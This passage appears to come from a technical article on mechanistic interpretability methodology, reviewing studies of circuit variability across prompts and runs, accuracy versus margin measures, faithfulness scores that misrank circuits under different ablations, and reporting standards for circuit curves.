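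Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists unrelated words and later repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the word that followed them the first time. The researchers made separate prompts from four groups of words, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They then found three circuits for each group in each model, using a new sample of prompts each time, with ACDC, a method that removes connections whose replacement barely changes the output.

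In the largest model, circuits from different word groups had an average overlap of 0.366 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), and circuits from the same group had an overlap of 0.385. Most of the difference between circuits was variation between runs, so the low overlap between groups is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three runs for a group. Despite this, circuits worked about equally well on prompts from other runs for the same group.

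The researchers then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the words for which they had found the extra connections and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. The supposedly specialised connections were therefore useful for almost any word.

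The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the same model, circuits found with rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words had 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the slightly larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Curves would help because they allow comparisons at equal sizes. When the researchers ranked connections with integrated gradients and tested ten sizes, circuits did at most 4.6 points better on their own word group than on the others, and sometimes did worse.

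To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also trained six small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. The methods found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task. The evidence still covers only two simple behaviours, and because these circuits do not separate word positions, specialisation could exist at particular positions.

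If different inputs give different circuits, the experimenter should test each circuit on the other inputs. If every circuit works on all the inputs, they are probably alternative selections from one redundant mechanism, and no single list of units is the circuit for the behaviour. If each works only on its own inputs, the model may use several mechanisms, and an average curve would hide the differences between them. In either case, the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with new prompts and random seeds and report how much the curves vary.

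The ranking method is another source of variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used integrated gradients and RelP to find circuits of heads and blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks.

### Accuracy and margin

An accuracy curve can stay flat even when every removal weakens the behaviour. Xu found two examples by measuring both accuracy and the logit difference, or margin.

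| Model and task | Change in accuracy | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B, indirect-object identification | +0.6 points | 3.95 to 0.95 |
| OLMo 1B, completing a date range | −0.6 points | Down by 1.98 |

In the first example, Xu removed five heads that attend to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. This cut the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's from about 52 to 2.6, but accuracy did not fall. In the second example, the model had to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The margin, which is the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, was about 5 before the ablation.

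An accuracy curve can stay flat even when every removal has an effect. Suppose the margin on a prompt is 4.5 and four units contribute 1 each. Removing them in turn leaves margins of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the answer stays correct throughout. A researcher looking only at accuracy might conclude that the units are irrelevant or redundant, although each removal lowered the margin by 1.

The margin can also be misleading because it ignores every token except the two names. The intact OLMoE model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of all prompts some other token, such as a function word, ranked above both names. If an ablation lowered both names' logits equally, the margin would stay the same even if the model stopped answering with a name. It is best to plot both margin and accuracy, because margin is better for detecting whether a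 unit contributes and accuracy is better for detecting whether the behaviour fails.

### Can a faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score ranks the better of two equal-sized circuits higher. They define the better circuit as the one whose answers more often match the full model's on 100 test prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled from other prompts. On a task about years, they count valid answers instead. Their faithfulness score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on a separate set of 100 prompts. They call it misranking when the score ranks the worse circuit higher.

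They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each of four tasks in pretrained models, and compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table shows how often the score ranked the worse circuit higher with different replacement values. The last column shows how much lower the higher-ranked circuit's test result was, on average, when the score misranked circuits under resampling.

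| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss under resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

The researchers also used ten small models built to contain known circuits. In these models, misranking of ACDC's circuits rose from 8.4% under resampling to 51.9% under zero ablation.

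Misranking was common, but the resulting loss was usually small under resampling. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points could easily be chance. Under zero ablation, however, misranking learned-mask circuits led to an average loss of 11.75 points. Using several scores helped only partly. In the pretrained models, the worse circuit ranked higher on each of three different scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these the loss was at least five points.

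The rates are higher under mean and zero ablation partly because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Scores computed with another replacement were therefore tested against performance under different conditions. The increase shows that the order of circuits depends on the replacement, as Miller and colleagues had found for the scores themselves, but it does not show that resampling gives the right order.

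Geng and colleagues argue that replaced activity causes misranking by changing the inputs to a circuit's units. In 100 clear cases of misranking, they restored random selections of the full model's original signals outside both circuits, trying up to 50 selections per case. In 96 cases, at least one selection led the score to rank the better circuit higher on both validation and test prompts. This supports their explanation, but so many attempts could also reverse some close rankings by chance. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens.

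Their experiments compare circuits at one size per task, so they do not show whether an area computed over many sizes would also misrank circuits. If the misranking is due to chance, averaging over sizes should reduce it, though by less than averaging independent measurements would, because circuits from one ranking share units and prompts. If the replacement makes the worse ranking score better at every size, that ranking will also score better on area.

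The replacement could also favour the worse ranking only at small sizes, where most of the network is ablated. Suppose ranking B is better than ranking W by 0.02 at every size, but the replacement adds 0.05 to W's score for circuits of up to 10% of the network. On a linear axis, this adds only 0.005 to W's average, so B's average is still higher. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, those sizes take up two-thirds of the range, so W's average rises by 0.033 and overtakes B's. An area computed on a logarithmic axis, such as Compactness, may therefore be more vulnerable to this error than one computed on a linear axis, such as CPR. Computing the area with several replacements would show whether the order of the rankings depends on the replacement.

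### What a published curve should state

To let another group repeat the experiment, a paper should give:

- **Model and prompts:** the exact model version, the prompts, and which of them the researchers used for ranking, tuning and testing.
- **Units:** what counts as one unit, and whether keeping a unit also keeps all its outgoing connections. This choice changed accuracy by up to 85 points in the copying study.
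- **Ranking:** the method and its settings, whether the order uses signed or absolute scores, how it breaks ties, and the ranked list itself.
- **Replacement:** the value that replaces each unit's activity and the inputs it comes from.
- **Output:** each measure, with its raw value for the full and the fully ablated model.
- **Curve:** the order of removal, every size tested, the scale of the axis, and the formula for any summary.
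- **Controls:** how the researchers matched the random sets, how many they drew and how much the results varied, along with the curve for at least one unrelated task.
- **Repeats:** the number of runs with new seeds and prompts, and the variation between runs and between prompts.
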